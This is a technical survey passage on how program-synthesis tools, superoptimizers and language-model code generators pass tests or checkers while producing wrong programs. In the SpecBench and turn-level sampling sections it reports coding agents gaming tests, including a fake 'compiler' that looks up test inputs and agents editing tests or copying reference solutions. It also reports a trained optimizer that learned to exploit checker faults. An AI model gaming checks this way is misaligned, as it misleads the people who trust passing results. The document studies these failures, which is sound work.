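| Source of new tests | Same number of generations | Same running time |
|---|---|---|
| Random inputs | 55% | 49% |
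| Counterexamples to programs that pass all tests | 35% | 71% |
| Counterexamples to any program | 65% | 76% |

The comparison with equal numbers of generations favors random tests, partly because the version using them had twice the population. That version also started with about a thousand tests, which let it distinguish between programs that a few counterexamples would score equally. But running so many tests takes time, so counterexamples did better when each version had the same running time.

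Checking programs that have already failed a test gives the search more guidance, because even though these programs can't be correct, their counterexamples become new tests. In a longer 2018 paper, also called *Counterexample-Driven Genetic Programming*, Błądek, Krawiec and Swan found that the best policy was to check programs that passed at least 75 percent of the tests. Checking every program produced many tests that exposed the same fault.

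Genetic programming can also fit formulas to measurements, where matching the data is an even weaker guarantee. *Solving Symbolic Regression Problems with Formal Constraints* (Błądek and Krawiec, 2019) uses the force of gravity between two masses as an example. Besides fitting the data, the formula should give a force that is never negative, stays the same if the masses are swapped, and increases when either mass increases.

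According to *Shape-constrained Symbolic Regression* (2021), Błądek and Krawiec found that ordinary genetic programming was very unlikely to produce formulas that meet such constraints. *Using Shape Constraints for Improving Symbolic Regression Models* (2021) reports that unconstrained formulas were highly likely to behave unexpectedly even on noise-free data. Adding constraints fixed the behavior but made the fit slightly worse. These results concern approximate fits, so they don't show how often a program that passes exact tests is wrong.

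### Language models in the loop

A language model can propose any formula that it can write, so its search space is much larger than the Peano grammar. Bharti and colleagues tested three OpenAI reasoning models on 133 loop-invariant tasks for programs in the language C. The solver Z3 checked each proposal, and any counterexample went into the next prompt. All three models solved every task within the limit of five proposals:

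| Model | First proposal | Second | Third | Fourth | Rejected proposals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 133 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| o1-mini | 128 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| o3-mini | 95 | 28 | 8 | 2 | 50 |

An earlier system, LEMUR, had solved 107 of the tasks with GPT-4 and averaged 4.7 proposals. The reasoning models needed fewer proposals, although they could write just as many wrong formulas. This supports the earlier point that the quality of proposals can matter more than the size of the space. Some of the rejected proposals were malformed formulas that Z3 couldn't read, rather than spurious ones.

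These counts aren't directly comparable with LoopInvGen's 19 to 88 rounds, many of which produced only part of an invariant. The tasks had also been public since 2018, so the models may have seen similar loops or the answers in training. But the result doesn't seem to depend on this one benchmark, since *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) reports correct invariants for all 110 programs in a set that includes arrays and nested loops.

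One rejected proposal in Bharti and colleagues' experiment was the formula sn = i − 1, where sn and i are program variables. Z3 returned the counterexample i = 0, size = −2, sn = −1, a state in which the loop has ended with the wrong result. The formula was true of every real run, but it was too weak for the proof because it allowed this state, which the program never reaches. The model's next proposal required i to be at least 1, which excludes the counterexample.

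A conventional CEGIS search can exclude every program that fails an earlier counterexample. *AutoCedar* (2026), which uses a language model to write access-control rules, notes that a language model gives no such guarantee. The model may fix the latest failure and bring back an old one. AutoCedar still checks every accepted policy against the full target, so a repeated mistake only delays the search.

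A limit on the number of rounds is also safe if the tool reports failure when it reaches the limit. *ConVer* (2026) uses a language model to write contracts, which state what each function requires and guarantees. It allows up to five rounds of repair, then up to five more in a CEGIS loop that keeps the accumulated counterexamples. If no proof has succeeded by then, it reports the result as inconclusive.

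Two systems for writing regular expressions (patterns that match text) show how much depends on the checker. In *Counterexample Guided Learning in the Large using Reasoning Agents* (2026), the checker determines whether the proposed pattern matches exactly the same strings as the target. If not, it returns strings that the pattern wrongly accepts or rejects. It can also group many similar strings into one counterexample, so the model has to fix the whole group at once.

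*Counterexamples as Feedback for Agent Self-Correction* (2026) uses sampled tests and leaves exact equivalence checks to future work. With detailed counterexamples as feedback, the final pass rate reached 90 percent after four turns. Further tests exposed weaknesses, so some of the patterns that passed were probably wrong.

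## Experiments that draw more samples from a language model

A language model can write a different program each time it receives the same prompt. In *repeated sampling*, a tool draws K programs from the model, runs each on the unit tests, and returns one that passes them all, or reports failure if none does. Raising K makes the tool search more programs but leaves the tests unchanged. Unlike in the loop-invariant experiments, no solver checks the program before the tool returns it.

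### Stricter tests as a measure

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured how often programs sampled from language models pass the available tests but are incorrect. They used HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short Python tasks, and HumanEval+, a later version that adds many more tests to the same tasks. They counted a program as spurious if it passed the original tests but failed the added ones, which served as held-out tests. They examined at least 200 programs per task from models ranging from Vicuna 7B to GPT-4o, and 50 per task on a similar benchmark, MBPP.

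In one task, the program should return the positive numbers in a list. The model CodeGen wrote a program that also cut each number down to a whole number, and it passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers. Another program sorted number words but dropped repeats.

Some failures are less clear. One program gave the right output but was too slow on large inputs, and another raised an error on an empty list, a case the task description may not cover. HumanEval+ can also miss faults, so its count may be too high for some tasks and too low for others. Stroebl and colleagues left out 14 HumanEval tasks and 57 MBPP tasks on which the two test sets contradicted each other or the checking code seemed faulty.

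The weaker a model was on its first attempt, the larger the share of its passing programs that were wrong. This relationship was close to linear across model families. A weak model therefore can't catch up with GPT-4o, however many samples it draws, if its passing programs are right less often than GPT-4o's first attempts. Tasks with poor tests caused most of the effect. On 70 of the 150 HumanEval tasks that remained, more than a tenth of the passing programs were wrong.

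To find the best K, Stroebl and colleagues scored a correct program 1 and subtracted a penalty of 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8 for a wrong one. Reporting failure scored 0, and they subtracted nothing for computing. They shuffled the samples 1,000 times and calculated the average score for each K up to 200. With a penalty of 4, the best K was 5 or less for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models in the main comparison. With a high enough penalty, the best choice was not to try. They have no evidence about which penalty applies in practice, and it surely differs between a throwaway script and security software.

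The share of wrong programs rose with K, steeply for Llama 3.1 70B and slowly for the Code Llama models. Stroebl and colleagues couldn't explain the difference.

### One easy task and one hard one

Later successes are less reliable, even though each sample is independent of the ones before it, because easy tasks drop out early, leaving the harder ones. In a small example based on Stroebl and colleagues' estimates for Llama 3.1 8B, each sample is correct 87 percent of the time on an easy task and 13 percent of the time on a hard one. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones.

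Suppose a tool runs 1,000 searches on an easy task and 1,000 on a hard one, and each search stops at its first passing program:

| Attempt | Easy searches still running | Hard searches still running | Correct programs accepted | Wrong programs accepted | Wrong share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 250 | 20% |
| 2 | 98 | 653 | 170 | 145 | 46% |
| 3 | 10 | 426 | 64 | 93 | 59% |
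| 4 | 1 | 278 | 37 | 60 | 62% |

Within each task, the share of accepted programs that are wrong is the same at every attempt, about 4 percent on the easy task and 63 percent on the hard one. But nearly all searches on the easy task end within two attempts, so later acceptances come almost entirely from the hard task.

If a correct program gains 1 point and a wrong one loses 1, the first attempt adds 750 points and the second adds 25, but the third subtracts 29, so the best limit is K = 2. If a wrong program loses 2 points, the second attempt subtracts about 120, so the best limit is 1. If a wrong program loses 4 points, the first attempt only breaks even.

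A small K above zero is a compromise for a tool that can't distinguish easy tasks from hard ones. If it could, it wouldn't need such a limit. With a penalty of 1 point for a wrong program, it should keep trying on the easy task until something passes and not try the hard task at all. If the penalty is less than about 0.6 points, even the hard task is worth unlimited attempts. *When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?* (2026) works out the case in which the odds are the same at every attempt. When wrong answers carry a penalty, more attempts can make a correct result more likely and still lower the expected value, even if computing is free.

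Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula for the chance of returning a correct program on one task. Let a be the chance that a sample is both correct and accepted, and s the chance that it is accepted at all. After K samples, the chance of success is

(a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)ᴷ)

The first factor is the share of accepted programs that are correct, which doesn't depend on K. The second is the chance that at least one sample passes, which approaches 1 as K grows. On the hard task, a is 0.13 and s is 0.3475, so the success rate can't exceed 37 percent. With ten samples it is already close to that limit, even though there is a 75 percent chance that at least one of the ten programs is correct.

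### What coverage counts

That 75 percent is the hard task's *coverage*, the chance that at least one sample is correct. For a whole benchmark, coverage is the share of tasks with at least one correct sample. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) found that coverage keeps growing over a very wide range of sample counts. On CodeContests, a benchmark of programming-competition problems, the coverage of a small model, Gemma-2B, rose from 0.02 percent with one sample to 7.1 percent with 10,000. On SWE-bench Lite, a benchmark of real bug reports from software projects, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct's coverage rose from 15.9 percent with one attempt to 56 percent with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time reached 43 percent.

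Brown and colleagues also found that on 11.3 percent of the SWE-bench Lite tasks, the tests could give different verdicts on the same program. Two tasks involve Python sets, which have no fixed order, and some of the generated programs passed only when the elements happened to come out in the order the tests required. With 250 attempts per task, a single lucky run is enough for a task to count as solved. Coverage was similar when they removed all the tasks with inconsistent tests.

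On 35 of the 122 CodeContests problems that could be checked, the tests rejected at least one solution that the dataset lists as correct. Some tests required one particular answer where the problem allowed several, and others used inputs that the problem statement ruled out. These faults cause tests to reject correct programs, not to accept incorrect ones.

The two papers agree that coverage grows with more samples and that a proof checker can turn that coverage into correct results, but they disagree about unit tests. Brown and colleagues grouped unit tests with proof checkers as automatic verifiers and concluded that higher coverage on tasks with such verifiers directly improves performance. Stroebl and colleagues reply that a test suite that accepts some wrong programs caps performance, however high coverage goes.

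They therefore also disagree about whether many samples from a cheap model can replace one from a strong model. Brown and colleagues report that five attempts per task with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6 percent of SWE-bench Lite for about $11 in total, while one attempt with GPT-4o solved 24 percent for $39. But they used the same tests to select the successful programs and to score them, so an incorrect program that passed would count as a solved task. We can't infer from HumanEval results how many such programs there were.

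Iyengar later ran 80,403 programs from Brown and colleagues' CodeContests samples, accepting those that passed each problem's public tests and using the full test suite to determine which were correct. On most problems, the public tests accepted no wrong programs, but on a few they accepted many. The ceiling that Stroebl and colleagues describe is real, but it varies greatly between benchmarks, and even between tasks in one benchmark.

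### Tests written by a model

Most users have no test suite as thorough as HumanEval+. A system can instead prompt a language model to write tests, then return the candidate program that passes the most. This often works better than other selection methods. In *Learning to Generate Unit Tests for Automated Debugging* (2025), selecting among ten candidate programs with three generated tests for each found correct programs more often than selecting with a trained scoring model. *Dynamic Scaling of Unit Tests for Code Reward Modeling* (2025) chose among 200 programs per question and found that selection improved as the number of generated tests rose toward 100.

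A generated test can be faulty in two ways. It may state the wrong expected output, so it rejects correct programs and accepts wrong ones. Or all the candidate programs may give the same output on its input, so it can't distinguish between them. *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs* (2026) trains its test generator to avoid both faults, because choosing programs by tests works only if enough of the tests are free of each fault.

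Adding more tests of the same mixed quality soon stops helping. In *ACES* (2026), the results of choosing the program that passed the most tests stopped improving at about 50 to 100 tests. Giving more weight to informative tests worked better, and 100 weighted tests beat 500 unweighted ones on every benchmark.

Other systems look for inputs on which candidate programs produce different outputs, as FlashProg does. *S* (2025) has a model propose inputs, runs the candidates on them, and gives the model the outputs to compare, so it doesn't need expected outputs written in advance. *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding* (2026) uses an agent to search for such inputs. One of them showed that a program was wrong even though it had passed all of a benchmark's tests.

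A generated test is weakest where the program and the test share a misunderstanding. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Trap*, added one misleading sentence to each task description and left the task and its hidden tests unchanged. A model then wrote 64 programs, and generated tests chose one. The results on HumanEval+ for two of the five models were:

| Model | Description | First program correct | Chosen program correct | At least one of 64 correct |
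|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Original | 83.2% | 86.7% | 95.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Misleading | 70.4% | 73.3% | 86.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | Original | 83.7% | 85.8% | 90.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | Misleading | 69.4% | 72.0% | 84.0% |

If the added sentence wrongly says, for example, that a list is never empty, a program that fails on an empty list looks reasonable, and a model that has read the sentence is less likely to test that case. For the 32B model, the share of tests that contradicted the false statement fell by 18.9 percentage points. When He and colleagues removed the sentence from only the test writer's prompt and kept the same 64 programs, the system chose a wrong program over a correct one less often.

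Even with the original descriptions, selection achieved only part of the possible gain in accuracy. With 64 programs from GPT-4o-mini, coverage was 12 points higher than the accuracy of a single program, but selecting one of the 64 raised accuracy by only 3.5 points. Selection worked better on LiveCodeBench, a set of newer problems, where it raised the 32B model's accuracy by 12 of a possible 17 points.

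A model that sees the tests can also fit its program to them. In *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (2025), models revised their bug fixes using generated tests, and 14 of 22 such fixes failed the hidden tests. Telling the models only whether a fix had passed didn't solve the problem. Fewer fixes then passed the generated tests, but slightly fewer passed the hidden tests too.

### More samples or more checking

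Orlanski, Roberts and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto Optimal Code Generation*, measured what extra tests are worth when the number of samples stays the same. A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters wrote the programs. From each set of 64, the tool discarded those that failed and returned the most common of the rest. The table gives the share of tasks on which that program was correct:

| Tests per program | CodeContests | HumanEval | MBPP | Programs checked per second (CodeContests) |
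|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.6% | 84.2% | 66.4% | about 65,000 |
| 1 | 15.7% | 87.6% | 76.1% | 132 |
| 10 | 17.1% | 92.5% | 86.1% | 121 |
| All | 20.7% | 96.0% | 90.0% | 3 |

A program counted as correct if it passed every test, so the bottom row is the best any selection method could do with these samples. A single test brought most of the benefit on CodeContests, while on MBPP going from one test to ten helped as much as the first test had. Using ten tests came within four points of using the full suite on all three benchmarks, and was about 40 times as fast on CodeContests.

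Stricter checking can lower the success rate when there are few samples. Iyengar studied attempts to fix real software bugs, with a language model scoring each fix. With only one attempt, rejecting every fix that scored below 0.5 lowered the success rate from 32.5 to 25.1 percent, because some correct fixes were rejected and there were no other attempts to use instead. The best policy was to accept everything with one attempt, apply a lenient threshold with two, and apply a stricter one with four or more.

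Extra checks also help less when they make the same mistakes. Iyengar compared one verdict from a language-model judge with the majority of nine. On a set of mathematics questions, the majority accepted more of the right answers (95.5 percent, up from 93.1) but also more of the wrong ones (53.4 percent, up from 50.7). A third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. On a set of science questions, however, the majority rejected more wrong answers, and with 64 samples the success rate rose by 4.8 points. Unit tests are an extreme case, because rerunning a reliable test always gives the same verdict.

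When a checker rarely accepts wrong answers, many more samples can be drawn before it is likely to accept one. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that a judge accepted 1 of 2,186 wrong answers on a question-answering benchmark. If the judge's errors are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one wrong answer is 0.5 percent over 10 wrong attempts and 4.5 percent over 100. Under the same assumption, tests that accept a quarter of wrong programs, as in the two-task example, have a 94 percent chance of accepting at least one in 10 wrong attempts.

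A tool can also keep sampling after the first program passes. In *The Price of an Explanation* (2026), a model wrote up to 16 programs per task, each meant to reproduce a few worked examples. Stopping at the first program that reproduced them used 73 percent fewer samples but solved 56 tasks on average, compared with 66.3 when the model wrote all 16. Stopping once two such programs made different predictions used 38 percent fewer samples and still solved 66.3. As in Strata, a disagreement between two passing programs revealed an error.

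*Valid Stopping in Adaptive Generator-Verifier Loops* (Hegazy, Jordan and Dieuleveut, 2026) gives a stopping rule that is guaranteed to keep the chance that the first accepted candidate is wrong below a level chosen in advance, even if the generator adapts to the checker's feedback. The rule uses records of earlier searches, with candidates labeled as correct or incorrect, to estimate how strongly the checker's recent scores indicate a correct candidate. It accepts a candidate only if this evidence passes a threshold set to meet the guarantee.

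The new search must resemble the recorded ones, so a new model would need new records. Hegazy and colleagues tested the rule on protein design, where the checker gives a graded score. Unit tests that report only pass or fail would give the rule less information, though a run of earlier failures is still a sign that the task is hard.

### Whether stronger models shrink the problem

The counting arguments imply that a model that proposes more correct programs should return fewer wrong ones. Stroebl and colleagues' results fit this, since programs that passed the tests were more often correct when they came from stronger models. But Iyengar reanalyzed their samples and found that stronger models' wrong programs were more likely to pass the tests. HumanEval's original tests accepted 1.5 percent of Vicuna 7B's wrong programs and 31 percent of GPT-4o's.

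Both findings can be true because they measure different things. Suppose a strong model is right 87 percent of the time and a weak one 10 percent. At the acceptance rates above, 100 samples from the strong model yield 87 correct programs and about 4 wrong ones that pass, so 4 percent of its passing programs are wrong. The weak model yields 10 correct programs and 1.35 wrong ones that pass, so its share is 12 percent. The strong model is the safer choice, but easy tests miss most of its remaining errors. *Variation in Verification* (2025) found a similar pattern when language models judged answers. Weak models made obvious errors, such as contradicting themselves, and these became rarer as models improved.

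People also give stronger models larger tasks. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 tasks, from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. The agents could see tests that checked each feature individually, and the held-out tests combined features. For a database, for example, the visible tests might check joining and grouping separately, and a held-out test would use both in one query. Each task had a reference program that passed both sets of tests.

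Nearly all agents passed almost all of the visible tests. Stronger models did better on the held-out tests, but even the strongest scored lower on them than on the visible ones. The gap for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was 43 to 48 percentage points under all three search strategies tried. The worst gaps grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the size of the reference program, though size explained only about a fifth of the variation. One agent produced a practical example of Kanade's memorizing program, a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up the test inputs in a table.

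Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap "reward hacking", but it also includes good-faith attempts that don't work as a whole. The gap measures the share of tests failed, so it isn't a false-acceptance rate. The study also tracked the gap as the agents kept working, which makes it relevant to search breadth. More steps didn't reliably close the gap. The typical gap grew late in the search under two of the three strategies and stayed roughly level under the third. These agents revised their programs after seeing test results, which gives them more chances to fit the tests than independent sampling does.

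Deliberate cheating seems to be much rarer. *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (2026) let an agent choose among several actions at each step and had a judge examine all 2,300 attempts that passed. The judge found cheating in 17, including 9 when the agent had four options per step and 4 when it had eight. It counted acts such as editing the tests or copying the reference solution, so these figures exclude honest mistakes that the tests missed.

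## Reported cases of wrong optimizations that were accepted

Held-out tests can be used to count the wrong programs a tool accepts, but they don't always show how those programs passed the tool's checks. A single failure can show this if both the original code and the rewrite are published. The cases here all come from superoptimizers.

### Floating-point code without a proof

Computers store most fractions in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of digits, so nearly every operation rounds its result. Adding the same numbers in a different order can therefore change the answer slightly. An exact equivalence check would reject a rewrite that does this, even if it is accurate enough for its purpose. Formulas about rounding are also hard to solve automatically.

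Schkufza and colleagues extended STOKE to floating-point code in *Stochastic Optimization of Floating-Point Programs with Tunable Precision* (2014). The user sets how much error to allow, measured in *units in the last place*, or ulps. One ulp is the gap between neighboring floating-point numbers, which grows with the size of the number. In the standard 64-bit format, five ulps are about 10⁻¹⁵ for numbers just above 1, and 10 for numbers near 10¹⁶.

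When a proof isn't feasible, the method runs a second random search, over inputs instead of programs. The search moves from input to input, favoring those on which the target and the rewrite differ more. Any difference above the permitted error proves the rewrite wrong. But the search is certain to find the largest error only if it runs forever, so a finite run sets no upper limit on the error, and a rewrite that passes may still be wrong.

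This kind of search works best when the error grows gradually toward its maximum, because each step then helps determine where to look next. If two programs differ only at one isolated input, the search is little better than random testing.

### A sign function that is wrong at zero

Schaap (2022), in the Delft University of Technology bachelor's thesis *Evaluating Stochastic Floating-Point Superoptimization with STOKE*, tested STOKE on a function that returns 1 if a floating-point number is positive, −1 if it is negative and 0 otherwise. STOKE optimized the function five times, and every rewrite was wrong at zero. One returned −1 and the other four returned 1.

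The 64-bit format has only two bit patterns for zero (one for 0 and one for −0), so random tests would almost never include either. A solver would have found the error easily. The original version of STOKE called a solver once the tests passed, but according to Schaap's poster on the study, the tool relies on randomized tests by default.

The wrong rewrites were no faster than the compiler's version. Ten million calls took about 4.37 seconds with either, and the difference of under 3 milliseconds was not statistically significant. STOKE ranks programs by estimated speed, so it can select a wrong program that runs no faster in practice.

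Schaap's second function adds up a given number of evenly spaced values, beginning with a value called "start". STOKE usually found no improvement, but once it returned a version that was one instruction shorter and could loop forever. Schaap blames rounding, since adding a small floating-point number to a large one can leave the large one unchanged. The printed code fails for a simpler reason. Its loop ends only when a counter equals 1, but the counter is 0 on the first pass and equals the number of values on every later pass. The results are:

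| Number of values | Original | STOKE's rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or fewer | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | start | 2 × start |
| 2 or more | the correct sum | never finishes |

This program probably passed because of the test generator. If the generator picks the number of values at random from all 32-bit integers, about half will be zero or negative, and the correct answer for those is 0. Most of the others will be in the hundreds of millions or more, and Schaap found that STOKE couldn't generate tests for long loops, probably because it treats them as infinite. Nearly all the remaining tests would then have skipped the loop, so almost any loop body would have passed.

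### A wrong rewrite reported as a success

Another Delft thesis, Kowalewski's *Evaluating STOKE* (2022), repeated some of STOKE's original experiments. One benchmark, p21, cycles through three values, a, b and c. It returns b if x equals a, a if x equals c, and c otherwise. If a, b and c are 1, 2 and 3, it turns 1 into 2, 2 into 3, and 3 into 1.

Kowalewski reports that STOKE removed 15 instructions and cut the running time by 51 percent, the best result in the replication. But the four remaining instructions in the printed listing do not read x. They copy c into the output register and clear another register, so with the values above the rewrite always returns 3.

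If a tester picks all four inputs at random, x equals a or c about once in two billion tests. In ordinary use, x is always one of the three values, and the rewrite is wrong for two of them. A proof would have covered both kinds of input, and it was feasible because the formula contains only comparisons and simple bit operations, so the run almost certainly relied on tests alone.

Another rewrite's output depends on where the array is stored in memory. The original function combines the array elements at positions i, j and k. The rewrite computes the right value, but its last instruction copies that value to the output only if the final byte of the array's address contains an odd number of 1 bits. Otherwise the function returns k. The rewrite is wrong for half of the addresses at which an integer array can start, so the tests it passed must have used almost only addresses from the other half.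 Kowalewski counts this rewrite as a success too.

A function that adds up the distances along a route passed every test that STOKE generated, but crashed when Kowalewski put it back into the full program.

STOKE's maintainers call it a research prototype that "isn't production ready". They list areas where it has worked well, such as code without jumps, and several of the Delft functions fall outside those areas. But p21 has no loop, and it comes from STOKE's own benchmarks.

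### Two checkers with the same fault

A faulty checker can accept a wrong optimization. In *Learning to Superoptimize Real-World Programs*, Shypula, Yin and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network to optimize machine code. They collected 25,141 functions from open-source projects and compiled each one with gcc, once without optimization and once at the aggressive "-O3" setting. The network first learned to imitate the -O3 versions and then tried to beat them.

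Their main training method, SILO, repeats the following steps:

1. The network writes a new version of a function.
2. The system runs the new version on tests and passes it to two solver-based equivalence checkers.
3. If the new version passes and has a lower estimated running time than the version in the training data, it replaces that version.
4. The network trains on the updated data.

Both checkers covered at most four rounds of any loop and had 150 seconds per program. For comparison, Shypula and colleagues also trained the network with REINFORCE, a standard method that adjusts the network according to the score of each attempt. They then had each network write ten candidates for each of 3,129 new functions and counted the functions on which at least one candidate beat -O3. Finally, they read the successful candidates themselves:

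| Network | Improved, by automatic checks | Improved, after human review |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of gcc only | 1.2% | 1.0% |
| REINFORCE | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| SILO | 8.3% | 5.9% |

The automatic checks credited SILO with improving about 260 functions, of which about 185 remained after the review. For the other roughly 29 percent, every supposed improvement was wrong, even though it had passed the tests and both checkers.

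The most common error was a deleted branch. One function, smtp_is_end, checks whether a piece of text begins with a period followed by a line break, which is how the email protocol SMTP marks the end of a message. In readable form, the two versions are:

```
Original:
    if the first character is not ".", return 0
    if the second character is CR or LF, return 1
    otherwise, return 0

Rewrite:
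    if the first character is not ".", return 0
    otherwise, return 0
```

CR and LF are the characters that mark a line break. The rewrite always returns 0, so it would never detect the end of a message. Random tests are unlikely to expose this error, because only one in 32,768 random character pairs is a period followed by CR or LF.

Both checkers nevertheless reported that the programs were equivalent. The function has no loop, so the limit of four rounds had no effect. Shypula and colleagues think the checkers mishandled jumps. When they removed a jump that didn't affect the rewrite's behavior, both checkers correctly reported a difference. According to its log, the second checker also finished early without modeling memory, although the right answer depends on two characters stored in memory.

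Two checkers provide less protection if they share code. According to the STOKE maintainers, the work in *Semantic Program Alignment for Equivalence Checking* (Churchill, Padon and colleagues, 2019) grew out of STOKE's code, so a fault in the code shared by its checker and STOKE's could cause both to give wrong results.

A fault in a checker can also lead to more wrong rewrites over time in SILO. Once the checkers accept a rewrite that deletes a branch, it enters the training data as an example to imitate, and the network learns to delete branches in other functions. Shypula and colleagues observed this and described the results as exploits that the network had learned to generalize.

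### Whether the stronger learner made more errors

SILO found over six times as many real improvements as REINFORCE, but also far more false ones. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference in false improvements. If 29 percent of REINFORCE's roughly 28 credited functions had been wrong, the review would have removed about eight, but it removed few, if any.

But these results don't show that a stronger search produces a larger share of wrong programs, because the two learners differ in how they learn as well as in how much they find. SILO keeps every accepted rewrite and trains on it repeatedly, so a single wrong rewrite that passes the checkers can have a lasting effect. REINFORCE kept improving the same five or six validation programs and didn't seem to apply what it had learned to other programs.

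The imitation-only network doesn't fit a simple pattern either. It found about as many real improvements as REINFORCE, but the review removed about six of its credited functions, or about a sixth. That is too few to conclude much.

SILO may not even have searched more broadly. On a separate set of 25 small bit-manipulation tasks, REINFORCE found improvements for three during training and SILO for two. By the end, REINFORCE could still produce one of its three, and SILO could still produce both of its two. Shypula and colleagues suggest that REINFORCE may explore more widely but retain less of what it finds. SILO's errors may therefore have come from retaining more of what it found rather than from searching more broadly. A clearer experiment would use one trained network, vary only the number of candidates per function, and have people review the results at each setting.

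### Rewrites that are correct only under conditions

A sound proof can still lead to a wrong result if it relies on a condition that the program's users don't meet. *Conditionally Correct Superoptimization* (Sharma, Schkufza and colleagues, 2015) deliberately accepts such conditions. Many of the fastest versions of a routine match the original only for some inputs, and an ordinary superoptimizer has to reject them because it has no information about which inputs will occur.

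Suppose a loop adds 1 to each element of one array and stores the results in another. A faster version reads four elements at once and then writes four results. Both versions give the same results if the arrays don't overlap. But if the second array starts at the first array's second element, the original loop reads its own earlier results. If every element starts at zero, the original loop writes 1, 2, 3, 4, while the faster version writes 1, 1, 1, 1.

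Sharma and colleagues write that the main difficulty is finding useful conditions and proving that the programs agree under them, especially when there are loops. They combine testing with automatic provers and abstract interpretation, a technique for deriving facts that hold on every run of a program. The resulting code was often several times faster than a production compiler's. However, the proof no longer applies if someone copies the code into a program where the condition doesn't hold.

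Some accepted rewrites depend on a condition that nobody stated. In Kowalewski's replication, STOKE replaced a function that counts the 1s in a 32-bit number with one instruction that counts the 1s in a 64-bit register. The number fills only the lower half of the register, and the usual calling convention on Linux doesn't specify what the upper half contains. The rewrite is correct only if the upper half is zero. It usually is, because most 32-bit operations clear it, but if a caller leaves any 1s there, the count will be too high.

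### Undefined behavior in Souper

C leaves the result of some operations undefined, such as adding 1 to the largest signed integer. A compiler may assume that this never happens, so it can replace "x + 1 > x" with "true". On most processors, the addition wraps around to the most negative integer, which would have made the comparison false. C permits the replacement, but it changes what a program does if the program relied on the wraparound.

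Souper looks for such opportunities systematically. Sasnauskas, Ketema and colleagues (2017), in *A Synthesizing Superoptimizer*, describe a version that uses CEGIS and requires a proof for every replacement. It still broke programs, and besides defects in Souper itself they identify three causes:

- The program already contained undefined behavior that the ordinary compiler happened to treat harmlessly.
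- A faulty LLVM optimization had introduced undefined behavior into a correct program before Souper saw it.
- The solver was wrong. In one case, a program misbehaved because Z3 had returned an incorrect result, and its developers quickly fixed the bug.

With the first two causes, the proof can be sound. Souper proves that the replacement agrees with the code it receives wherever that code is defined, but the user wants the program to keep working as before. Whether the replacement counts as wrong depends on which of these requirements is the specification. With the second cause, the user's program was correct, so the user can fairly blame the compiler.

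Several programs in SPEC, a standard set of performance benchmarks, misbehaved until Sasnauskas and colleagues stopped Souper from exploiting undefined behavior. They also used Souper to compile LLVM and its C compiler, Clang, and the resulting build failed 92 of the compilers' own roughly 17,000 tests.

In every failure they inspected, LLVM or Clang had executed undefined behavior. They believe this was the cause but admit that the evidence isn't strong. Every replacement that triggered a failure also used the same feature, which carries facts about separate branches past the point where the branches rejoin. A bug in that feature would produce the same pattern. Fixing the undefined behavior in LLVM and rerunning the tests would help distinguish the two explanations.

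### Errors beyond a verification bound

A bounded check can miss errors that appear only beyond its limit. Suppose a function adds up a list of bytes and caps the total at 1,023, and a rewrite leaves out the cap. Four bytes add up to at most 1,020, so a checker limited to four loop iterations, like the ones Shypula and colleagues used, would report the two versions as equivalent. Their results can differ for a list of five bytes, because the total can then exceed 1,023.

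Limits on the size of numbers can hide errors in the same way. A check that covers only integers up to 1,000 will accept (x + y)/2 as the average of two 32-bit numbers, even though x + y overflows above about 2.1 billion. Sketch's proofs have both kinds of limit.

Tests can cover some of what a bounded check misses. Twenty random bytes add up to about 2,550 on average, so one test with a 20-byte list would almost certainly reveal the missing cap. But if the test generator drops long loops, as STOKE's seems to, the tests and the bounded check both cover only short loops. A bounded check would still have caught Schaap's faulty sum, which is wrong even with only one value to add.

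### From cases to rates

These cases don't show how often superoptimizers return wrong programs. Schaap tested only three functions, and chose the sign function partly because zero and invalid numbers make it awkward. People are also more likely to report a striking failure than an uneventful success. But some errors go unreported because nobody recognizes them, as with p21.

Estimating the rate of wrong optimizations requires checking every one in a known set. *Provably Correct Peephole Optimizations with Alive* (2015) translated more than 300 LLVM optimizations into a language built for automatic proof and found that eight were wrong, or less than 3 percent. Compiler developers had written those optimizations by hand, so the figure doesn't apply to optimizations found by machine search.

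The 29 percent figure for SILO comes from machine search, but the network doing the search had trained on its checkers' mistakes. Souper's 92 failures are failed tests. Souper made about 85,000 replacements while compiling LLVM, and a single wrong one could have caused many of the failures.

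## Audits of machine-written GPU code

Language models write many GPU kernels, because small speedups in these routines can save a lot of computing. The kernels that pass a benchmark's tests give researchers large sets of accepted programs to recheck, and several groups have audited such kernels.

### How KernelBench accepts a kernel

Each KernelBench task gives a model a reference program in PyTorch, a framework for neural networks, and the model writes a faster version. The 250 tasks range from single operations (level 1) through chains of operations (level 2) to complete networks (level 3). According to *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026), the benchmark runs the model's kernel on five random inputs, all of the same size. It accepts the kernel if the outputs are close enough to the reference's.

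Machine-written GPU code is superoptimization checked by tests, without proofs of correctness. The benchmark allows small differences in output because a fast kernel often adds numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding.

### The AI CUDA Engineer and its correction

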